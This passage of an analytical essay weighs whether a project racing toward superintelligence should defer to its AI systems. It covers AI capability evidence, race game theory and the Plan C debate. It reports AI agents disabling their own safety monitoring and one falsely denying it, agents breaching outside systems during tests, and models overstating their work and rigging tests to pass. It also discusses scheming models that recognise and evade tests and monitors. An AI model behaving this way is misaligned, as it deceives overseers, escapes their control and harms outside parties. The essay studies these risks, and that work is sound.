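Mowshowitz's claim is less convincing in a world that has solved alignment. A handover is safe only if people can build superintelligence that reliably does what they intend. If they can, they can also build one that gives advice, carries out tasks and leaves authority with elected governments. The handover is better only if people's misuse of such obedient AI is a greater danger than AI rule. Alexander's reason for handing over the sovereignty layer is that he fears wars and coups by people more than he fears fully aligned AI. He may be right about nuclear weapons, but someone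 who trusts courts, elections and divided control more than he does could reasonably disagree. The claim therefore depends as much on a judgement about human institutions as on the technology.

Not building superintelligence would also leave other dangers unsolved. Alexander lists nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the disasters that aligned AI might prevent. Suppose these carry a 0.3 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and that ten years of safety research would cut the risk from building superintelligence from 50 to 20 percent. Each year of waiting would then remove about 3 percentage points of risk and add at most 0.3, so waiting would be worthwhile. If another year of research later removed only 0.1 points, people who cared only about avoiding catastrophe should stop waiting. These assumptions justify a long delay but not a permanent ban. For someone who thinks alignment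 is impossible, building would never become the better choice.

Stopping short of superintelligence would not guarantee that people stayed in charge. In Plan A, AI development pauses at about the level of top human experts, but the systems still outnumber people, think much faster and do most of the work. A society could gradually hand its decisions to billions of such systems without anyone building something smarter. To prevent that, governments would have to limit the number and authority of AI systems as well as their intelligence.

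Mowshowitz's alternative also requires governments to act together. A company can decline to build superintelligence, and its refusal may slow others or persuade a government to act. But if it has four months left and its rivals will not stop, its refusal alone will not prevent superintelligence from being built.

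## Whether AI systems are capable and honest enough for the work

A project whose rivals will not stop must still decide whether its AI systems would do the work better than its staff. During 2026, AI systems matched or beat the best people at several kinds of work, nearly all with results that people can check. Their honesty has been less impressive, especially on the hard-to-check tasks that a project in a hurry would most want to hand over.

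### What AI systems can do

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's part in it. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, but it at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of it.

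This shows how much Claude does rather than how well, and Claude did the grading. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, looked at results instead. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, its staff concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

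METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts its share below half, because a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments too. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>.

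Doubling both labour and computing power doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone raises it only 1.46 times. A project that defers to AI systems in an emergency can multiply its labour almost overnight, but not its data centres. If Tadepalli is right, the project would gain less speed than Anthropic's record suggests.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 coding sessions up to April, people typically did most of the planning and Claude decided how to carry it out. But Claude's planning is improving. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

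AI has far surpassed people in mathematics. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

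Forecasting is closer to what a diplomat or a general does. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

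A project could therefore reasonably give its AI's predictions of a rival government's next move as much weight as a professional forecaster's. The AI's skill at choosing a response is harder to test. A forecasting contest can check whether China signed an agreement by August, but not whether it would have signed a different one that nobody offered.

AI systems do less well at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models that top its own capabilities index. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He adds that its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they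 are no longer simple errors. They are presumably harder to test for too.

### Why this may not carry over to strategy and alignment

People could accept Claude's proof without trusting Claude, because the checker would have rejected any number of wrong arguments and one right argument was enough. A project that asks an AI for a strategy has no such checker, so it may accept a wrong argument that sounds right.

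The same difference affects training, because developers reward a model for answers that pass some check. More training with a proof checker produces more correct proofs, but a grader who can only judge how good the work looks will also reward flawed work that looks good.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each attempt at a task has a true quality and a persuasiveness, which vary independently, and the grader sees only their sum and picks the best-looking of 100 attempts. If the spread of persuasiveness is *s* times the spread of quality, the chosen attempt will on average look about 2.5 × √(1 + *s*²) units better than a typical one but be only about 2.5 / √(1 + *s*²) units better, where one unit is the spread of quality.

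| Spread of persuasiveness relative to quality | How much better the chosen attempt looks | How much better it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a perfect check) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

As checking gets harder, the work the grader chooses looks more impressive but is actually worse. It is still better than average if quality and persuasiveness are independent. If bad work tends to come with the most persuasive write-up, the grader may pick something worse than average.

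In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt describes having AI reviewers assess other AI systems' work on very hard tasks. The reviewers' ratings were surprisingly poor guides to actual progress, partly because the systems that cheated and exaggerated had accomplished less but looked better.

Alignment researchers can measure whether a training method makes today's models cheat less, but not whether it will still work on a model much more capable than any that exists. A project needs to know the latter before it lets AI build a successor. Grand strategy is even harder to test, because nobody can rerun the race with a different strategy.

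Greenblatt expects this to slow safety research more than capability research. Suppose AI makes capability research ten times faster but safety research, whose questions are vaguer, only three times faster. Four months of delegated research would then produce forty months of progress on capability and twelve on safety. The project would be in more danger than before, even though both kinds of research had sped up.

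There are also reasons to think AI systems could be capable enough. People who reason well about one subject often reason well about others, and the forecasting results suggest that AI judgement extends some way beyond mathematics and code. Greenblatt's complaint is partly that models barely try on conceptual and written work that a program can't score. Better training might therefore draw out ability they already have.

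Researchers can test AI systems by giving them long, messy real-world tasks and having people study what happened. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call these open-world evaluations. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar #22* says that they are hard to create and make models difficult to compare, but that they may be the best way to see what the leading systems can do.

### What the systems have done unasked

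By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September.

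On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Over-persistence is a plausible explanation, since an agent trained to finish its tasks may treat a monitor as another obstacle, like a missing file or a wrong password. The false denial is harder to excuse, and it matters more to a project that would have to rely on its AI systems' own reports.

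AI agents being tested have also targeted outside organisations. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), from a Korean developers' forum, reports that a group of agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report on three events in October, in which agents tried to exploit Epoch's website during another organisation's alignment evaluation.

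This evidence doesn't show how often AI agents misbehave. Companies run enormous numbers of agents and publish the cases they happen to catch, so nineteen cases may be very few or far too many.

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes more ordinary dishonesty. He had mostly used two Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on long, difficult jobs with little supervision. They overstated what they had done, played down problems, and claimed to have finished when they had stopped early. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new code. The model described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility.

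He tried not letting the AI stop until it had gone through a checklist and promised, in set words, that it had completed every step. Sometimes it made the promise without having completed them all. He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task. He writes that he would call such behaviour "pathologically dishonest" in a human colleague.

He also says his way of working probably brings out the worst in the models, and that people who work closely with them on typical programming tasks should see less bad behavior. When he asked directly whether a job was complete, the AI usually admitted at once that it wasn't. He has not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct, clearly intentional lie. The models he used are now several releases old.

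Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is much more pessimistic about where this leads. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), his reason is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but he starts from the same behaviour that Greenblatt describes and considers what happens when a much more capable system does it.

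### Poor work, reward-seeking and scheming

Suppose a project asks an AI whether a new model is safe to build on, and the AI wrongly answers yes. Its report could read the same in each of three cases. The AI may have done plausible but poor work, running the easy tests, skipping the difficult ones and writing a confident report. It may have been reward-seeking, and tampered with the tests to get a good grade. Or it may have been scheming, and approved the model because the model shares its hidden aims.

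Poor work, reward-seeking and scheming call for different responses. More careful checking catches poor work. It also restrains a reward-seeker, but only while the AI expects to be caught, and full deference removes most of the checks. A schemer would welcome deference because it has been behaving well to get it.

Greenblatt calls the behaviour he sees now "apparent-success-seeking", which falls somewhere between poor work and reward-seeking. He thinks it comes from a jumble of habits from training rather than a coherent plan or deliberate sabotage. But he also explains how the same training could produce schemers. If cheating earns rewards in training, and companies keep the training methods whose models look good in use, they will favour models that game training while hiding this from customers. Schemers fit that description, but so do some less dangerous systems.

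| Failure | Behavioural tests | Interpretability | Outside assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible but poor work | Strong where experts know the answer, weak where they disagree | Little help, except perhaps to show that the model knows it skipped something | Can redo a sample of the work |
| Reward-seeking | Fairly strong if the model doesn't recognise a chance to cheat as a trap | May show the model reasoning about its grader | Can look for cheating the developer missed or preferred not to see |
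| Scheming | Weak, since the schemer is trying to pass | Potentially the most useful method, but unproven against a capable schemer | Can compare training records, incidents and internal data |

Behavioural tests involve putting a model in a situation and observing what it does, but the model may realise it is being tested. This matters least in tests for poor work, because a model that can't do a job usually still can't when it knows it is being tested, though it may try harder. A reward-seeker will behave well when it suspects a test, and a schemer needs to recognise only the tests that could expose it in order to avoid detection.

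An example shows how much it matters whether a model can recognise tests. Suppose a project thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model is scheming. It runs 20 tests. Each test would catch a scheming model 30 percent of the time if the model didn't recognise it as a test, and never if the model did. An honest model always passes. The project's model passes all 20.

| Share of tests a schemer would recognise | Chance that the model is scheming after 20 passes |
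|---|---|
| None | 0.02% |
| Half | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| All | 20% |

If the schemer recognises nine tests in ten, the project learns little from a perfect record, and it can't easily tell which row applies. The example also assumes that the tests are independent. If all 20 share a giveaway, such as an invented company with an implausible name, a schemer that notices it once may recognise them all.

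In his essay on deference for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes another danger that might appear only after testing. Someone could feed an AI a message that turns it against its owners, and the AI could pass the message on to other copies. A project that tested each copy alone would miss this. He also warns that if a project improves its AI's test results while the AI is scheming, the improvements may not carry over once the project has trained the scheming away.

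Interpretability means examining the calculations inside a model instead of its behaviour. It could in principle expose a scheming model that passes every behavioural test, if researchers can recognise deceptive reasoning when it occurs. But they need real schemers to check that a detector works. They can train a model to scheme for this purpose, although a model that began scheming unintentionally may look different inside. And if developers use the detector to decide which models to keep, they may end up with a model that has learned to evade it.

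Even a perfect lie detector would show only whether the AI believes its own advice. Greenblatt similarly doubts that monitoring for deceptive thoughts could support full deference by itself, because AI would set the overall strategy and nobody could check whether that strategy was good.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators began working inside the leading AI companies in October 2026. Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees and compared them to resident bank examiners. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations work within agreed limits and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove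 confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows why such access is useful. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

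The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly twice the earlier pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company says it "may imminently meet".

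METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic in May, after reviewing an earlier risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence. Outside reviewers with good access can evidently find where a company has assessed itself too favorably.

Everyone else still has to take much of this on trust. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Lorica notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models. The assessment took eleven weeks, which is nearly two thirds of a four-month lead. Assessors already based at the company could start sooner, but they would be no better than its own staff at judging a strategy that nobody can check.

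### Evidence that alignment has improved

Some evidence supports Anthropic's claim that its models are getting better. When it introduced Mythos Preview in spring 2026, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far on nearly everything it could measure. Greenblatt thinks blatant cheating was probably worse in earlier AI systems. He also found that Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly unfinished than Opus 4.5, though he attributes most of the improvement to its larger working memory.

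He expects further progress. In April he gave about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour he had described would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45 percent chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts were for tasks about as hard for future models as his tasks were for the models he used. Companies want to fix such problems because they annoy paying customers. But he thinks similar faults will very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

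The monitoring record is also mildly reassuring. According to IT之家, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and its live monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. Most of the blocked actions may have been harmless. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People read about 50 of them, the ones the system ranks as most urgent. The low numbers could mean that the agents rarely misbehave, or that the monitors miss much of what they do.

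In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives several reasons to discount signs that alignment is improving. Companies try to raise their models' scores on the alignment measures they have, so the scores may improve faster than alignment itself. Models misbehave most on tasks at the limit of their abilities, and a fixed set of tests falls further below that limit as models become more capable. When given impossible tasks and clearly told not to cheat, Mythos Preview still cheated about 20 percent of the time, much like earlier models.

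Incidents can also increase while the rate of misbehavior falls. If agents misbehave a tenth as often but take a hundred times as many actions, there will be ten times as many incidents, and each could do more damage because the agents are more capable. Anthropic is unsure what would happen to alignment if AI systems came to build their own successors. The Decoder quotes the company's concern that rare failures could compound, becoming "more frequent but less understood" until people lost control.

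### Results that would change the case for delegation

A project should choose its tests, and the results it would accept, before the race gets close, because leaders with four months left will be tempted to accept whatever results they have. The results that matter also differ between research, diplomacy and military planning.

| Domain | Would justify more delegation | Would justify less |
|---|---|---|
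| AI research | The AI volunteers flaws in its own work, and predicts well which safety methods will fail on stronger models | Capability work speeds up much more than safety work, or agents weaken monitoring again after retraining |
| Diplomacy | Its forecasts of rivals' responses beat diplomats', and it reports every private offer it receives | Separately questioned copies disagree about what they discussed, or officials prefer deals that are worse for them |
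| Military planning | Its plans beat staff officers' plans against human opponents and survive changes in wording and deadlines | It escalates near a deadline, or officers stop catching errors that someone planted |

In research, the most useful test would be one where the examiners know something the AI doesn't. They could plant flaws in its data, ask for a progress report, and see whether it mentions them without prompting. Greenblatt's models often missed an obvious flaw until he asked about it, then spotted it immediately. A perfect score would be convincing only with a large sample, since an AI that reported all 60 planted flaws could still miss as many as one in twenty in the long run.

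Researchers could also ask the AI which of several safety methods will stop working on the next, more capable model, record its predictions, and check them once that model is built. Accurate predictions across several generations would be evidence of good judgement on a question that matters for building successors. A project in a four-month race may only see one or two generations, so someone would have to start collecting predictions now. A good record would justify letting the AI choose more of the research, but it would not rule out scheming, because a scheming AI would also have reason to predict accurately until a wrong answer served its goals.

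In diplomacy, the forecasting results already justify using AI as an adviser. Letting it negotiate alone would require evidence of loyalty, which the bargaining experiments did not test. A government could have another AI secretly offer its negotiator a deal that benefited both systems at the government's expense, and see whether the negotiator reported it. The offer would have to look real, because even a disloyal negotiator would report one it suspected was a trap. Several unreported offers would be a strong reason to return the AI to drafting, but several reported ones would be weaker evidence of loyalty.

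In military planning, the simulated crises suggest that an AI planner's stability should be tested first. One that loses its restraint under a deadline should not command anything, however well it plans supplies. If a planner's advice stayed the same across rewordings, languages and time limits, and its plans beat those of experienced officers against human opponents, commanders could sensibly rely on it for more of the planning. Automatic defence against drones or missiles needs a narrower test, because engineers can stage thousands of realistic attacks and count the mistakes, whereas nobody can stage a realistic nuclear crisis.

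## Whether delegation would calm the race or speed it up

Even if all these tests gave good results, a project could make the world more dangerous by deferring to its AI systems, because its rivals would react. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competing teams respond to one another. The model leaves out a great deal, but it helps work out which effects of delegation matter most.

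### A model of the race

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the powerful AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

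Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore cuts its own safety and overtakes whenever

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

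The leader can't be more careful than Δ/*e* without losing, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity, so the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

For example, suppose that full precautions take ten months, the leader is two months ahead (so Δ is 0.2), and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win with a level just under 0.3. Winning that way is worth almost 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.25 before the follower gives up, and the leader then wins with a 75 percent chance of disaster.

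| Lead | Disaster risk if enmity is 0.4 | If enmity is 0.8 | If enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 75% | 88% | 90% |
| 2 months | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| 4 months | 0% | 50% | 60% |

Halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead. A project can't easily double its lead without alarming its rivals, but some ways of reducing enmity, such as sharing discoveries or merging projects, reassure them.

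Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can be dangerous. They assumed capabilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. With two teams and µ = 1, their formulas give these average risks.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk if enmity is 1 | If enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even its own | 50% | 0% |
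| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A leader cuts its precautions when it sees a rival close behind, and has less reason to when it can't see the rival. Adding competitors usually raises the risk. When enmity is 1 and all teams' capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises it from 67 to 83 percent.

### What delegation changes

Delegation could either increase or reduce how far precautions set a developer back. If AI systems do reliable safety work at machine speed, full precautions might set a developer back five months instead of ten. A two-month lead would then be 0.4 of the setback, and with enmity at 0.8 the risk would fall from 75 to 50 percent. But if the main precaution is having people check the work, faster AI means that each month of checking gives up more progress. If full precautions set a developer back twenty months,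 the same lead would be only 0.1 of the setback, and the risk would rise to 88 percent. Greenblatt expects AI to speed up safety research less than capability research, which makes a larger setback more likely.

Enmity depends on what the rival thinks it will suffer if it loses. A government might tolerate second place if it expected a fair settlement, but probably not if it had read Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, which lists sabotage as an option. Delegation itself could also raise enmity, because the rival would have to trust both a foreign company and its AI.

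Delegation would also hide progress. A project that stops asking people for approval may speed up its research several times over while using the same buildings and as much electricity as before. In the model, not knowing rivals' progress tends to make everyone safer. This probably doesn't hold for real governments, because the teams in the model know the true odds and act on them calmly, while frightened officials with no information are more likely to assume the worst. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and so to reach agreements.

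In the example with the two-month lead, an agreement to take full precautions would give each side four times what it gets from racing, raising the leader's payoff from 0.25 to 1 and the follower's from 0.05 to 0.2. But the follower could then cheat by reducing its safety to just under 0.8, which would let it win and get almost 0.8. AI negotiators might find the agreement sooner than diplomats would, but the follower would still have this incentive.

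### Beliefs that make racing self-defeating

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states would not be tempted to cheat if they took their own reasons for racing seriously. The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that whoever gets there first gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow from them.

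If superintelligence could defeat any army, including one with nuclear weapons, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. The state that built superintelligence would also be in mortal danger if it lost control. Losing control would be more likely because the advantage can be decisive only if capability grows too fast for others to catch up, and such fast growth leaves little time to develop methods of control. Even if the project kept control, its few leaders would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, so a US government that raced to protect democracy from China could lose it to them.

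Journalists often call the race a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. Their illustrative payoffs, arranged to fit that definition, are as follows.

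| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 10 for us, 10 for the rival | 0 for us, 2 for the rival |
| We race | 2 for us, 0 for the rival | 1 for us, 1 for the rival |

If a state believes with probability *p* that its rival will hold back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore the better choice if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

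The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is set at 2 here. If that value is *T* and the other numbers stay the same, the state needs a confidence of at least 1/(11 − *T*).

| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| 10 or more | No level is enough |

In a post quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hunter Ash argues in effect that *T* is high. He reasons that a country can answer a nuclear attack but could do nothing once a rival had secretly built an obedient superintelligence. He thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent. His figure makes sense if sole control of superintelligence is worth about twice as much as mutual restraint, say 20 against 10. Racing alone is then worth 20 times the chance of avoiding disaster, which exceeds 10 whenever disaster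 is less than 50 percent likely.

Ash and *The Manhattan Trap* disagree partly about what states want. A state that wants only to survive has little to gain from dominating the world, and *T* stays low even if superintelligence is fairly safe. A state that is ambitious, or that sees dominance as the only reliable way to survive, may value dominance much more. *The Manhattan Trap* shows that the usual defensive argument for racing undermines itself, but it doesn't show that a government seeking dominance would be irrational by its own standards.

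Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds that this requires each side to have enough confidence that the other is constrained too. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

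An example from *The Manhattan Trap* shows how much inspections could matter. In it, the United States is 90 percent sure that it could control superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, and it considers Chinese success no better than losing control. The United States therefore builds, because the risk is 10 percent if it does and 20 percent if it holds back. If inspectors could reduce the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5 percent, holding back would be the better choice, even if the United States didn't change its view of China.

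Inspectors may be able to find a superintelligence project, but they would struggle to detect delegation. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because such a project would need enormous data centres that do little else. Companies now run research agents in data centres that may also serve customers, and letting those agents act without approval is a change in software. A treaty limiting computing power could still leave each side unsure how much of its rival's research was under human control.

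Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, thinks the gain from breaking any AI treaty would be tremendous. He proposes a public agreement that the punishment should always exceed the gain, partly so that a future superintelligence would know how people wanted the breach put right. This might deter a state that expected its AI to respect such agreements. But a state that planned to cheat would presumably also try to train its AI to ignore such agreements.

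### Striking before the rival defers

A government that expected a rival to soon defer to its AI systems might attack first. According to Katzke and Futerman, a racing project could avoid provoking an attack if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far it had progressed, or expected to win themselves. But if rivals don't understand the stakes, nobody needs to race them. A project that large would also be hard to hide, and rivals who expect to win must be very close, which leaves the leader no time for safety work.

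Better security would make it harder for rivals to keep up by stealing the leader's AI, but that would give them more reason to use force. Cyberattacks and conventional weapons could make an attack more likely, because the attacker may hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about the race in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict.

*Towards mutually assured cooperation* points out that states may recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, which would push them to act too early. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly objects that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal that states deter each other by threatening sabotage, involves a "relentless danger of preemptive action".

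Delegation makes waiting more dangerous because it speeds everything up. Suppose a government thinks there is a 25 percent chance that its rival is about to defer. Sabotage would cost the government 10, mostly through the risk of war, and failing to stop a project that does defer would cost it 60. If it waits a month, its spies will learn the truth. But if the suspicion is correct, there is a chance *w* that the rival's AI will by then be able to block any sabotage. The average cost of waiting is

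0.25 × (60*w* + 10(1 − *w*)) = 2.5 + 12.5*w*.

While people run the rival's research, *w* might be 10 percent, which makes the expected loss 3.75 from waiting and 10 from sabotage. If deference raises *w* to 90 percent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 13.75 and the government should strike at once, even though it still thinks its suspicion is probably wrong. The rival can do the same calculation and might defer early to be safe from attack, which would give the government a reason to strike even earlier. This is Fearon's commitment problem over weeks instead of years. Building data centres within the other country's reach, as Plan A proposes, is one way to keep *w* low.

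Automated military systems could turn a small clash into a large one. If each side's system answers every hostile move with one 10 percent stronger, the exchange is about 117 times as intense after 50 moves. Leaders would have seven weeks to intervene at one move a day, but less than an hour at one a minute. The clash escalates because each answer is stronger than the last move, and speed only shortens the time to intervene. If each answer were 10 percent weaker instead, fast systems would end the clash in the same 50 minutes.

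Stock markets have had a milder version of this problem. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices sharply down and back up within about half an hour, and an automatic five-second halt in futures trading helped stop the fall. Two armies could agree on a similar halt, but each would need to trust the other's systems to obey it, and a side that was winning might not want to stop.

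### The dispute over Plan C

If attempts to stop the race fail, safety-minded companies have to decide whether to stay in it. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues that they should. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that careful companies and countries must stop even if their rivals won't, and that employees should quit. Alexander prefers a global pause, but thinks people are throwing away their best fallback, which he calls Plan C. He uses that name for several of the AI Futures Project's plans, not only the Plan C in *AI 2040*.

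In Plan C, careful companies use their lead to work on safety and release their AI at the last moment. Alexander wants the leading companies to pause together for as long as they stay ahead of the nearest careless rival. They would then do alignment research with nearly superintelligent AI and have to rely on it very heavily, so Plan C would probably end in some form of emergency deference.

The race model gives Plan C some support. A larger lead lets the winner be more careful, and companies that pause together behave more like one team than several. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander for similar reasons. He argues that safety is expensive, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford it. He also argues that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and take more risks. Decker's post carries an advertisement from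 Mechanize, a company recruiting software engineers, though he says his views are independent of it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, grants what he considers Alexander's best point, that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, so many of the futures that turn out well depend on Plan C. He still thinks people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, and he doubts that stopping hurts Plan C as much as Alexander believes. In his view, employees who quit and raise the alarm influence events, and reasonable forms of unilateral stopping would probably help on balance even if the race continued.

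Mowshowitz also objects that pushing capabilities forward leaves less time before superintelligence. Suppose a careful company gains two months of lead by racing hard, but its discoveries bring superintelligence forward by a year for everyone. The world loses twelve months of ordinary safety research and gains two months of research with very advanced AI. The company comes out ahead only if a month with that AI is worth more than six ordinary months. Alexander could reasonably expect it to be worth far more, but that depends on whether AI on the brink of superintelligence does honest alignment work, which is the least certain part of the case for delegation.

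Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C would work just as well for people with bad aims. He draws on Alexander's earlier writing, which calls honest debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it favours whoever is right, and violence symmetric because it serves both sides equally. Buterin counts racing to get the strongest AI first as symmetric. He also sees a shift in Bay Area thinking from large coalitions to small ones, in which a few people who trust each other plan on behalf of everyone else.

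The race model strengthens his point. If every company considers itself the careful one and follows Plan C, they all accelerate and none of them gains a lead. The winner's safety approaches zero as the lead, Δ, does. The plan helps only if the others don't adopt it, and a company can't count on that after publicly explaining why the plan is right.

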